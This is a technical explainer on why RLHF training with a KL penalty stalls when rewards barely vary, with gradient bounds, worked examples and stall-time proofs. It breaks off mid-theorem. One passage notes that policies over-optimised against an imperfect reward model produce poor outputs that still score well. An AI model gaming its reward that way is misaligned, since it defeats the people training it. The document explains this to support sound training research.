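# Why RLHF with a KL penalty can stall when rewards barely vary across a model's outputs

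## How a language model is trained with a reward and a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements of its own outputs. The model writes answers to a prompt, a second model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Most versions also subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from where it started. In *Lecture 1* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert credits InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, with making the three-step recipe standard: imitate good answers, train a scoring model on human preferences, then run reinforcement learning against the scores.

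The algorithm uses differences between scores to update the model. When the model's likely answers to a prompt all score about the same, those differences provide little signal, and the reward can stay flat for a long time even though far better answers exist.

### From logits to a whole output

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens generated so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

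The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This goes on until the model produces an end marker or the output reaches a maximum length L. The probability of a whole output y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

Here π is the language model seen as a probability distribution over outputs, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy. For their proofs in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin, Wang and colleagues pad shorter outputs so that every output y has exactly L tokens.

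Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so every output is possible in principle. But an output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks quickly as the output gets longer. An output of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, comes up about once in 38,000 tries. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the probabilities of some sequences as "astronomically small".

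### Imitation first, then a reward model

RLHF starts from a model pretrained to predict the next token of ordinary text. The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on prompts x paired with desirable outputs y, which people or other models supply. SFT lowers the average of −ln π(y|x) over these pairs. This raises the probability of the supplied outputs, whether or not the model would have written them itself. The resulting model is the starting point for reinforcement learning, and a frozen copy of it serves as the reference policy, π_ref.

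The reward model comes next. An annotator, human or AI, reads two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. Asked for one sentence on why the sky is blue, one output might explain how air scatters short wavelengths more than long ones, while the other mumbles something about light and the atmosphere. A reward model r gives each output a score r(x,y), and the usual training method, the Bradley–Terry model, treats the gap between two scores as a statement about the annotator:

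probability of preferring y to y′ = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts r to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, as Lambert shows in *Lecture 2*, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the annotator prefers the higher-scored output, and a gap of 0.1 to a 52% chance. A reward model can therefore rank two outputs correctly while giving them nearly equal scores.

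### The objective

For one prompt, the reinforcement learning step tries to maximise

φ = E[r(x,y)] − λ KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)),

where E averages over outputs y sampled from the current policy. The full objective averages φ over the training prompts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when the two policies agree and large when the policy often produces outputs that the reference would rarely produce. The coefficient λ, which many papers write as β, sets how much reward a given amount of drift must earn to be worthwhile.

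The penalty is there because r only approximates what people want, and a policy optimized far enough against it produces poor outputs that still score well. In *Regularization*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert lists the symptoms: repeated text, switches between languages, excessive special characters, and mathematics that is easy to follow but ends in a wildly wrong answer. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) adds that the penalty also helps keep the model from forgetting skills it already had.

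Both terms of φ are averages over the same outputs, so they merge into a single average:

φ = E[r^KL(x,y)], with r^KL(x,y) = r(x,y) − λ ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

The quantity r^KL is the KL-regularised reward. With λ = 0.05, an output that training has made ten times as probable as it was under the reference loses 0.05 × ln 10, or about 0.115, from its reward. An output that has become a tenth as probable gains the same amount. At the start of training π equals π_ref, so the logarithm is zero for every output and r^KL equals r. The penalty therefore takes effect only after the first step, once the policy has moved away from the reference.

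### Three algorithms that push up above-average outputs

Nobody can list every possible output, so practical algorithms sample some and estimate the gradient of φ, the direction in which to change the model's parameters. The exact gradient is

∇φ = E[(r^KL(x,y) − b) ∇ln π(y|x)].

The factor ∇ln π(y|x) points in the direction that makes y more probable, and the bracket sets the size and sign of the step. Any baseline b that does not depend on y leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to one and so cannot all rise together. When b is the average reward, the bracket is the output's advantage, or how much better it is than average. The algorithms that Lambert treats as central in *Reinforcement Learning* differ mostly in how they estimate the advantage.

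Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network to predict the reward still to come at each token, and computes advantages relative to that prediction. It also clips its updates, so once a sampled token's probability has moved far enough in the favoured direction, that token contributes no further gradient until the algorithm draws fresh samples.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) needs no second network. It samples K outputs for the same prompt and compares the reward of each with the average reward of the other K − 1.

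Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of outputs for each prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and keeps PPO's clipping.

PPO and RLOO usually include the KL penalty in the reward, as r^KL does, while GRPO usually adds it to the loss as a separate term. Shah and colleagues compared four ways of estimating and placing the penalty and found that only one, including the plain log-ratio in the reward, gives the correct gradient on average. GRPO's usual version does not optimise φ exactly. Moving the plain log-ratio into the loss is worse, because its gradient there averages to zero, so in expectation the run has no penalty.

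### Reward variance, by example

Suppose a policy has four possible outputs for some prompt, each with probability 1/4, and their rewards are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The mean reward is 0.3. The table gives the advantages for a sampled group that contains each output once, at the start of training, when the penalty is still zero.

| Output | Reward | Reward minus mean | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
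|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.13 | −0.58 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.13 | −0.58 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.13 | −0.58 |
| D | 0.6 | +0.3 | +0.40 | +1.73 |

Each method raises the probability of D and lowers the probabilities of the other three. If every output had its own trainable logit, the exact gradient for that logit would be the output's probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the mean reward. This gives −0.025 for A, B and C, and +0.075 for D. A step of size 1 would raise D's probability from 25% to about 26.9%.

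If all four rewards are instead 0.2, every advantage is zero and no logit changes. The same happens if all four are 0.6, so the model gets no update whether the outputs are equally poor or equally excellent. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences in reward but can't create a difference when the rewards are equal.

Reward variance puts a number on this. For one prompt, it is the variance of the reward over outputs sampled from the policy:

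Var[r(x,y)] = E[(r(x,y) − E[r(x,y)])²].

In the example, the squared deviations are 0.01 three times and 0.09 once, so the reward variance is their average, 0.03. The variance also equals half the expected squared difference between the rewards of two outputs drawn independently from the policy, so only outputs the policy is likely to produce affect it much. It depends on the policy, the prompt and the reward model. Doubling every reward quadruples the variance, so Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

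A good output that the policy almost never writes hardly changes the reward variance. If the four tied outputs each have a reward of 0.2, and a fifth has a reward of 1.0 and a probability of one in a million, the variance is about 0.00000064 and the exact gradient on the fifth output's logit is about 0.0000008. Sampling would usually miss the fifth output, but even an algorithm that computed the exact gradient over all five outputs would take a tiny step.

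Reward variance differs from the variance of gradient estimates, which is the more familiar concern in reinforcement learning. A gradient estimated from a handful of samples scatters around the expected gradient, and researchers can reduce this scatter with more samples or a good baseline. When reward variance is low, the expected gradient itself is small, so more samples only give a more precise estimate of something close to zero. For example, when all four rewards are 0.2, RLOO's estimate has no scatter, but it is zero and gives no direction for improving the model.

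A stall is a long stretch of training in which reward barely rises even though the policy is still far from the optimum of the objective. Flat reward is not a stall if the policy's outputs are already about as good as they can be, or if λ is so large that the best policy under the penalty is close to π_ref.

In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved that the expected gradient for a prompt vanishes as the standard deviation of the rewards for the model's outputs shrinks, even when the expected reward is far from its best value. In 2025, Razin and colleagues extended the result to the objective with a KL penalty and gave a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the reward by a given amount.

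### Where the penalty survives

The KL penalty is still standard when a learned reward model supplies the scores, and Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations still used it as of 2026. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested periodically resetting the reference to a newer copy of the policy, by default every 200 steps. The resets worked better than a fixed penalty to the original reference or a penalty that shrank over time.

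Many recipes for training models to reason have dropped the KL penalty. In this training, a program checks whether an answer is correct, and the reward is typically 1 or 0. Such a checker is much harder to fool than a reward model, so the penalty is less necessary. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes the same change in the training of agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. The developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and the objective for agent training in the technical report *GLM-5* (2026) contains rewards minus their group mean and no KL term. Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have no reference policy. Lambert's group tested a small penalty for TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. The penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe set it to zero.

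Some training of this kind still uses the penalty. Lambert gives a fixed coefficient of 0.05 for open-instruct, an open-source training library. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites 0.04 as a common value and treats 1 as a stress test. Shah and colleagues found that a penalty can stabilize asynchronous training, where the samples come from a slightly outdated copy of the policy.

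*ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, used a KL penalty coefficient of 0.005 for 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and zero after that. In a run with no penalty, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy levelled off earlier than it did with this schedule. The early penalty probably helped keep reward variance up, since more similar outputs also tend to earn more similar rewards.

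A run can still stall with λ set to zero. In that case r^KL equals r throughout training, and four tied rewards still produce no policy update. With rewards of 1 and 0, a prompt that the policy solves with probability p has a reward variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a prompt it solves half the time and about 0.001 for one it solves once in a thousand attempts.

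## Proof that low reward variance makes the expected gradient small

When all of a policy's outputs earn the same reward, the policy gets no update. Exact ties are rare with a learned reward model, so a useful proof must also cover rewards that differ slightly, and rewards that differ a lot but only on outputs the policy almost never writes. We can write the gradient as a covariance between the reward and a second quantity that softmax keeps bounded, so the gradient must be small when the reward barely varies.

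Everything below concerns a single prompt and the exact gradient over all its possible outputs, so there is no sampling noise except where noted.

### The gradient as a covariance

As a sum over outputs, the objective for one prompt is

φ = Σ π(y|x) r^KL(x,y).

Both factors depend on the model's parameters, because r^KL contains ln π(y|x). The product rule therefore gives two sums:

∇φ = Σ r^KL(x,y) ∇π(y|x) + Σ π(y|x) ∇r^KL(x,y).

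Since ∇π = π ∇ln π, the sum on the left equals E[r^KL ∇ln π]. For the sum on the right, the reward model and the reference policy stay fixed while the policy trains, so ∇r^KL = −λ ∇ln π and the sum equals −λ E[∇ln π]. This extra term is zero:

E[∇ln π] = Σ π(y|x) · ∇π(y|x)/π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇ Σ π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0.

An implementation can therefore ignore r^KL's dependence on the parameters when computing the gradient. For the same reason, a plain log-ratio in the loss imposes no penalty on average.

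Statisticians call the vector ∇ln π(y|x) the score function, which has nothing to do with the score that a reward model assigns. Write it as s(y). It has one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which ln π(y|x) rises as that parameter increases. The covariance of two quantities a and b is E[(a − E[a])(b − E[b])], which is positive when they tend to be above their averages together. The mean of r^KL is φ and the mean of s is zero, so subtracting φ from the reward changes nothing on average and gives

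∇φ = E[(r^KL(x,y) − φ) s(y)] = Cov(r^KL, s).

Training raises a parameter if a higher value favours outputs with above-average reward, and lowers it in the opposite case. The expected gradient is the covariance between r^KL and the gradient of the output's log-probability, so it is exactly zero when r^KL is the same for all outputs.

The relevant variance is that of r^KL, which equals the reward variance only at the start of training. Later, the standard deviation (SD) of r^KL can exceed that of r by up to λ times the SD of ln(π/π_ref). Suppose every output for a prompt has the same reward, but training on other prompts has moved the policy away from π_ref on this one. The gradient for this prompt then comes entirely from the penalty and pulls the policy back towards π_ref.

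Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a model's traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. At the start of training, a prompt with tied rewards contributes nothing to the expected gradient, so it does not push the model toward higher reward or put pressure on any trait, good or bad.

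### The published bound

In 2025, Razin and colleagues proved a limit on the gradient for the objective with a KL penalty. If r^KL lies between −M and M for every output, then

‖∇φ‖ ≤ 6 M^(1/3) L J · Var[r^KL]^(1/3).

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, and L is the number of tokens in an output. At each position in an output, the Jacobian is the matrix that turns a small change in the parameters into the resulting change in the next-token logits. The Jacobian bound, J, is the largest factor by which any of these matrices can stretch a vector, over all positions and outputs for the prompt. The bound on the expected gradient does not include the expected reward.

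The proof starts by bounding the score function s(y). Under softmax, if the model picks token v, the derivative of ln p(v) is 1 − p(v) with respect to v's own logit and −p(w) with respect to the logit of any other token w. The absolute values of these derivatives add up to 2(1 − p(v)), which is at most 2. Passing from logits to parameters multiplies the gradient's length by at most J, so each token contributes at most 2J to the score function. An output has L tokens, so ‖s(y)‖ ≤ 2LJ.

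Razin and colleagues then pick a threshold c and separate the outputs whose r^KL is more than c away from the mean φ from those that are closer. They define a modified reward r̃, which equals φ for the far outputs and r^KL for the near ones. The gradient splits accordingly:

∇φ = E[r̃ s] + E[(r^KL − r̃) s].

Only far outputs contribute to E[(r^KL − r̃) s], because the two rewards agree everywhere else. Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability that a random quantity lands far from its mean, so the far outputs have total probability at most Var[r^KL]/c². For each far output, the two rewards differ by at most 2M and the score function has length at most 2LJ. The far outputs therefore add at most 4MLJ · Var[r^KL]/c² to the length of the gradient.

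For E[r̃ s], the proof goes through the output position by position. After a given prefix (the tokens so far), the gradient on the logit of token v is

p(v) × (expected r̃ if v comes next − expected r̃ before the choice).

Every value of r̃ lies within c of φ, so the two expectations differ by at most 2c. Since the probabilities p(v) sum to one, the gradient with respect to all the logits at this position has norm at most 2c. Multiplying by J, averaging over prefixes and summing over the L positions gives a bound of 2LJc. The same bound also follows in one step from subtracting φ from r̃ as a baseline and multiplying c by the largest possible norm of the score function.

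Together, the near and far outputs give

‖∇φ‖ ≤ 4MLJ · Var[r^KL]/c² + 2LJc.

A smaller c tightens the limit for the near outputs but puts more outputs in the far group. Razin and colleagues choose c = (M · Var[r^KL])^(1/3), which makes the two terms 4 and 2 times M^(1/3) L J · Var[r^KL]^(1/3), for a total of 6. The best choice of c is slightly larger and would lower the 6 to about 4.8, but the bound would still scale with the cube root of the variance.

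The theorem that Razin and colleagues proved in 2023 covers training without a KL penalty. With λ = 0, r^KL is just r, which both papers scale to lie between −1 and 1, so M = 1. The cube root of the variance is the standard deviation to the power 2/3, and the bound becomes

‖∇E[r]‖ ≤ 6 L J · SD[r]^(2/3),

which is the 2023 theorem. The 2025 version assumes M > 1, but its proof works just as well for M = 1.

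### A shorter argument with a tighter result

A covariance is usually bounded by the product of two standard deviations, without a cube root. That method also works here and gives a stronger bound. The derivation below was done for this report and is not taken from a published theorem.

The crudest version takes one line. Since ∇φ = E[(r^KL − φ)s] and the score function is never longer than 2LJ,

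‖∇φ‖ ≤ 2LJ · E|r^KL − φ| ≤ 2LJ · SD[r^KL],

because an average absolute deviation never exceeds the standard deviation. This already beats the cube-root bound by a factor of at least 3, and there is no need to split the outputs.

With a little more work, we can replace L with √L. Let u be any unit vector in parameter space. The slope of φ in the direction u is E[(r^KL − φ)(u·s)]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |E[ab]| ≤ √E[a²] · √E[b²], so the slope is at most SD[r^KL] · √E[(u·s)²].

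The quantity u·s is a sum of L terms, one per token. Given the tokens before it, each term averages to zero, because next-token probabilities sum to one. Terms at different positions are therefore uncorrelated: once the tokens up to the earlier position are known, the earlier term is a fixed number, while the later one still averages to zero. The variances of uncorrelated terms add, as they do for coin flips. The variance of a single term is at most J², since it is the variance of one entry of a vector no longer than J, drawn with the next-token probabilities. So E[(u·s)²] ≤ LJ². Pointing u along the gradient gives

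‖∇φ‖ ≤ √L · J · SD[r^KL].

A more careful calculation limits each term's variance to J²/2, which lowers the whole bound by a factor of √2. The constant can't be improved further in general, because the gradient's norm equals the new bound in some cases. One example is a tabular policy, in which every whole output has its own trainable logit, with two equally likely outputs whose rewards are 1 and 0. Here L and J are both 1, and the gradient's norm and the new bound are both 0.354.

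The standard deviation of r^KL can't exceed M, so the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is smaller than the published one by a factor of at least 6√L. It also shrinks faster. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the published bound falls by a factor of 10 and the Cauchy–Schwarz bound by about 32.

Avoiding M helps once training has moved the policy, because M has to cover every possible output, including ones the policy would almost never write. Suppose the log-probability of a 1,000-token output has fallen by an average of 0.2 per token, or 200 in total. With λ = 0.05, the penalty term raises that output's r^KL by 0.05 × 200 = 10, and M has to grow to match. The standard deviation hardly changes, because it weights the output by its probability, which is now e^200 times smaller.

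### A rare good output

Suppose a tabular policy has two possible outputs, one with probability 0.0001 and reward 1, and the other with probability 0.9999 and reward 0. At the start of training, when r^KL equals r, the numbers are as follows.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.0001 |
| Standard deviation of the reward | 0.01 |
| Cube root of the reward variance | 0.046 |
| Published bound, with M = L = J = 1 | 0.28 |
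| Cauchy–Schwarz bound, √L · J · SD | 0.01 |
| Exact length of the gradient | 0.00014 |

The exact gradient is about 0.0001 on the good output's logit and −0.0001 on the other's. If the remaining probability were spread over many outputs with reward 0, the gradient's length would be closer to 0.0001. Both bounds are much larger than the gradient's length in either case.

The published bound is loose mostly because of Chebyshev's inequality. With c = 0.046, the inequality gives an upper limit of 4.6% on the total probability of the far outputs, but their true probability is 0.01%. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is exact in this example, and the bound based on it is loose only because it assumes the score function varies as much as softmax permits. The policy picks the same output 9,999 times out of 10,000, so the standard deviation of the score function along the gradient is about 0.014. Multiplying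 that by the reward's standard deviation of 0.01 gives 0.00014, which is the actual size of the expected gradient.

The gradient therefore shrinks faster than either bound as the good output gets rarer. If that output's probability drops from 0.0001 to 0.00001, the gradient falls by a factor of 10, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound by about 3.2 and the published bound by about 2.2.

For long outputs, the published bound may be too loose to be useful. With 1,000 tokens, J = 1 and the same reward variance, it is about 280, but the gradient can't exceed about 32 even when rewards vary as much as possible between −1 and 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound for the same case is 0.32. For a real network, J may be far from 1 and can change during training. Both formulas are better guides to how the gradient scales with reward variance than to its actual size.

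Earlier work on reinforcement learning had shown that the gradient vanishes for a softmax policy that almost always makes the same choice. Razin and colleagues (2023) cite several of these papers and point out that this result is a special case of their theorem. To see why, suppose one output has probability 1 − ε and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The variance can't exceed the average squared distance between the rewards and the dominant output's reward. That distance is zero with probability 1 − ε and at most 2 otherwise, so the variance is at most 4ε.

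The expected gradient can also vanish when a policy is far from deterministic. For example, it is zero if the policy spreads its probability evenly over a thousand different outputs that all earn the same reward. This makes the 2023 theorem more relevant to language models, which Razin and colleagues say rarely produce near-deterministic distributions. However, reinforcement learning can push a model toward such distributions, as it did in the ReToolSQL run without a KL penalty.

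### High variance does not guarantee a large gradient

The bounds work in one direction only. Take a tabular policy with N equally likely outputs, half with reward 1 and half with reward 0. The reward variance is 1/4, the highest possible for rewards between 0 and 1. Each logit's gradient is 1/N times a deviation of plus or minus 1/2, so the length of the whole gradient is

√N · 1/(2N) = 1/(2√N).

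With 10,000 outputs this is 0.005, and with a million it is 0.0005. Every good output needs its own logit raised, and each has only a small probability.

A real language model shares parameters between outputs, which can make its gradient much larger than that of a tabular policy, which has a separate logit for each output. Suppose each output has 30 tokens and each token is one of two equally likely options, giving about a billion possible outputs. If the reward is 1 when the first token is "Yes" and 0 otherwise, the tabular policy's gradient has length 0.000015. For a model that generates token by token, with separate logits for each prefix, the gradient on the two logits for the first token has length 0.354, because changing those logits can raise the probability of all half a billion rewarded outputs at once.

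Sharing logits across contexts can also make the expected gradient zero, even when rewards vary. Suppose the model makes the same 30 two-way choices, but has one pair of logits per position, regardless of the earlier tokens. Let the reward be 1 if the output contains an even number of "Yes" tokens, and 0 otherwise. Half the outputs earn a reward of 1, so the reward variance is still 1/4. But fixing any single token leaves the expected reward at 1/2, because the other 29 tokens are equally likely to make the total even or odd. The choice at each position therefore has zero covariance with the reward, so the expected gradient is exactly zero.

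Sampled groups from this policy would contain both successes and failures, so RLOO and GRPO would compute large advantages and the parameters would move. But these updates would point in random directions and average out to zero. So although low reward variance predicts a small expected gradient, the expected gradient can also be small when the training log is full of mixed groups.

### PPO

PPO doesn't follow ∇φ exactly. It makes several updates on each batch of outputs and weights each advantage by the ratio π(y|x)/π_old(y|x), where π_old is the policy that generated the batch. Clipping takes effect when this ratio is above 1 + δ for an output with a positive advantage, or below 1 − δ for one with a negative advantage.

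For a version of PPO that treats the whole output as one action and knows the exact average reward, Razin and colleagues proved in 2023 that

‖∇PPO − ∇E[r]‖ ≤ (12LJ/δ) · TV,

where ∇PPO is the gradient of PPO's clipped objective. TV is the total variation distance between π and π_old, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of outputs.

Clipping can only remove terms from the gradient, so the proof bounds the total size of the removed terms. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the advantage is at most 2 in absolute value. The score function has norm at most 2LJ, so the removed terms add up to at most 4LJ times the probability of the clipped outputs. That probability is small unless the policy has moved. If a set of outputs has become more than 1 + δ times as probable as before, its probability has risen by at least a fraction δ/(1 + δ) of its current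 value, and the rise can't exceed TV. The outputs clipped from above therefore have probability at most 2TV/δ. A similar argument gives at most TV/δ for those clipped from below. Together, the clipped outputs have probability at most 3TV/δ, and multiplying by 4LJ gives the stated bound.

Each time PPO draws fresh samples, π equals π_old, so the TV distance between them is zero. PPO's expected gradient is then the ordinary policy gradient, with r^KL in place of r if the implementation puts the KL penalty in the reward. The gradient for a prompt with low variance in that reward is therefore small at the start of every round of updates.

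Later in the round, the TV term can make the published bound quite loose. With δ = 0.2, TV = 0.01, L = J = 1 and a reward standard deviation of 0.01, the limit on PPO's gradient is 0.88. A direct estimate does better. Each surviving term is an advantage times a score function of length at most 2LJ, so PPO's gradient is at most

2LJ · √(Var[r] + D²),

where the variance is under the current policy and D is the change in average reward since the round began. If D is 0.001, this comes to about 0.02. When all rewards are equal, D and the variance are both zero, and PPO has no gradient however far the policy has moved.

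A less common variant of PPO replaces clipping with a KL penalty. This penalty measures the distance from π_old, so it is zero at the start of every round, whereas the penalty in φ measures the distance from π_ref and can build up over the whole run. Razin and colleagues showed that when the π_old penalty has coefficient μ, the gradient differs from ∇E[r] by at most 4μLJ · TV. This difference is also zero at the start of each round, so the variant is no better at learning from a prompt with nearly tied rewards.

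GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can make its updates larger than these bounds suggest.

### Why Adam does not fix a mixed batch

Adam, the standard optimizer for RLHF, divides a running average of each parameter's recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. Small gradients can therefore produce steps of normal size, but this doesn't necessarily prevent training from stalling.

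Adam rescales the gradient of a whole batch, not of each prompt separately. Suppose a batch contains one prompt with a gradient of length 0.35 and another with a gradient of length 0.00014. If both act on the same parameters, Adam multiplies them by the same factors, so the second remains about 2,500 times smaller. The update then comes almost entirely from the first prompt, whose rewards already vary. Razin and colleagues made this argument in 2023, and they used Adam in the experiments where training struggled to improve rewards on prompts with low reward variance.

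The argument assumes that prompts share parameters. In a tabular policy, where each prompt has its own logits, Adam would rescale each prompt's exact gradient almost independently. The argument also assumes that only some prompts have low reward variance. If a reward model shrinks every reward by a factor of 1,000 and λ is zero, Adam takes nearly the same steps as before.

A low rate of good outputs is harder to fix than small rewards, even if every prompt in the batch has the same problem. With a success probability of 0.0001, most sampled groups contain no success and contribute no reward gradient. Adam can enlarge the occasional nonzero update but can't make up for the missing successful samples.

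### Why imitation can still learn

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same network and softmax, so it has the same score function, but it weights outputs differently. For a supplied output y*, SFT moves the parameters along s(y*) with weight 1. In the expected policy gradient, s(y*) has weight π(y*|x) · (r^KL(x,y*) − φ), which is tiny if the policy almost never generates y*.

In the example with the rare good output, the SFT gradient on that output has length 1.41, while the reinforcement learning gradient has length 0.00014. The SFT gradient is 10,000 times larger, a factor equal to one over the output's probability. It shrinks as the model learns to imitate the supplied outputs, but by then the loss is close to its minimum. Razin and colleagues add that value-based reinforcement learning, which trains a model to predict the reward of each choice, also avoids this kind of vanishing gradient.

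A linear classifier with softmax outputs provides a simple case for comparing training times. The correct label earns a reward of 1 and every other label earns −1. The inputs are orthogonal, so learning one doesn't affect another. For an input that the classifier initially gets wrong, with equal probabilities on all the wrong labels, reinforcement learning takes time at least proportional to 1/SD², where SD is the initial standard deviation of the reward. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes time at most proportional to ln(1/SD). At an SD of 0.01, these expressions are 10,000 and about 4.6.

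## Proof of how long training stays near its starting point

A proof that training stays near its starting point has to limit the gradient's growth as well as its initial size, because a gradient that starts tiny can grow as the policy moves and cut the stall short. Suppose a quantity x starts at 0.0001. If x grows at a rate equal to x, it reaches 1 after about 9.2 units of time. If it grows at a rate equal to x², it takes 9,999 units.

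In 2025, Razin and colleagues did this for gradient flow, which is gradient ascent in the limit of very small steps. Training time t is continuous and corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so a thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.001 correspond to one unit of time. They track the variance of r^KL, which limits the size of the gradient at every moment of training.

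### How fast the variance can grow

Let Φ be the full objective, the average of φ over the training prompts, and let V be the average variance of r^KL over the same prompts. At the start V equals the average reward variance, V₀. Moving the parameters changes the variance for a prompt in three ways: through the outputs' probabilities, through the mean φ, and through the penalty inside r^KL. The shift in the mean contributes nothing, because deviations from a mean average to zero. The other two effects give

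dV/dt = E[(r^KL − φ)² s(y)·∇Φ] − 2λ‖∇Φ‖²,

where s(y) is the score function and E averages over prompts and outputs.

The term with λ arises because the gradient of r^KL is −λ s(y). Its contribution for one prompt is −2λ times the covariance of r^KL and s, which is −2λ∇φ. It is never positive. Training makes outputs with high r^KL more probable, and the penalty then lowers their r^KL, which narrows the spread. Razin and colleagues drop this term, so their limit on the growth of V holds for every λ.

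For the remaining term, recall that s(y) is never longer than 2LJ. From here on, J is the largest Jacobian norm over all prompts and over the whole stretch of training in question. As long as r^KL stays between −8 and 8, the published gradient bound gives ‖∇Φ‖ ≤ 12LJ·V^(1/3), because 6 times the cube root of 8 is 12. Together,

dV/dt ≤ 2LJ · 12LJ·V^(1/3) · V = 24L²J²·V^(4/3).

The exponent is above 1, as in the x² example, so a small V grows slowly even relative to its own size. Solving the inequality gives

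V(t)^(1/3) ≤ V₀^(1/3)/(1 − u), where u = 8L²J²·V₀^(1/3)·t.

The limit is useful while u is below 1. Integrating the gradient's length over time shows that the parameters have moved at most 3/(2LJ) · ln(1/(1 − u)). The expected reward for any prompt changes by at most 6LJ per unit of distance, so it has risen by at most 9 ln(1/(1 − u)).

The proof must also show that r^KL stays between −8 and 8. It starts between −1 and 1 because r lies in that range. The penalty part can change by at most λ · 2LJ times the distance travelled, or 3λ ln(1/(1 − u)), which is below 7 while u < 1 − e^(−7/(3λ)). If r^KL reached 8 or −8 while u was still below this limit, the bounds would hold up to that moment and imply that r^KL had changed by less than 7. This contradicts the change of at least 7 needed to reach either value from the starting range.

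### The theorem and its constants

Let t_γ be the time at which the expected reward for some prompt has first risen by γ. Setting 9 ln(1/(1 − u)) equal to γ and solving for t gives the theorem:

t_γ ≥ min{1 − e^(−γ/9), 1 − e^(−7/(3λ))} / (8L²J²) · V₀^(−1/3).

If the average reward variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the guaranteed delay becomes 10 times longer. The reward that defines t_γ can be any score between −1 and 1, even one not used in training. It could be a perfect measure of what people want, so low variance under the reward model also delays improvement on that measure.

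The KL coefficient λ affects the guaranteed delay only when it exceeds 21/γ. Since γ is at most 2, λ would have to exceed 10.5, far above the values in common use. At ordinary values, the guaranteed delay is the same with and without a penalty.

The dependence on L and J comes from worst-case assumptions. Doubling the maximum output length divides the guaranteed delay by four, but this isn't evidence that longer outputs train faster. With L = 512, the factor 8L² is about 2.1 million. For V₀ = 0.001, γ = 0.5 and J = 1, the theorem then guarantees a delay of 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ units of time, which is about a quarter of one step of plain gradient ascent at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The theorem shows how the delay scales with reward variance, but it can't be used to forecast the length of a training run.

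V₀ is the average reward variance over all training prompts. If a tenth of the prompts have a variance of 0.25 and the rest have none, V₀ is 0.025, and V₀^(−1/3) is only 3.4. Updates from the prompts with varied rewards can change the policy's outputs on the others, because all prompts share the same parameters. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out fast improvement on a single low-variance prompt. It applies when variance is low across nearly the whole training set, and then it covers every prompt, including those outside the set.

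### A better exponent, without λ

The cube root comes from the published gradient bound. Using the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, √L · J · SD[r^KL], in the same argument gives a stronger theorem. Razin and colleagues do not give this version for general language models, so the full proof follows.

Averaged over prompts, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound gives ‖∇Φ‖ ≤ √L · J · √V, because an average of standard deviations is at most the square root of the average variance. The equation for dV/dt holds as before, and dropping the λ term leaves

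dV/dt ≤ 2LJ · √L·J·√V · V = 2L^(3/2)J²·V^(3/2).

Write S for √V, so that dS/dt is dV/dt divided by 2S. Then dS/dt ≤ L^(3/2)J²·S², and hence

S(t) ≤ S₀/(1 − w), where w = L^(3/2)J²·S₀·t.

The distance travelled is at most the integral of √L · J · S, which is 1/(LJ) · ln(1/(1 − w)). A reward between −1 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 1, so its expected value changes by at most √L · J per unit of distance. The gain is therefore at most ln(1/(1 − w))/√L, and

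t_γ ≥ (1 − e^(−γ√L)) / (L^(3/2)J²) · V₀^(−1/2).

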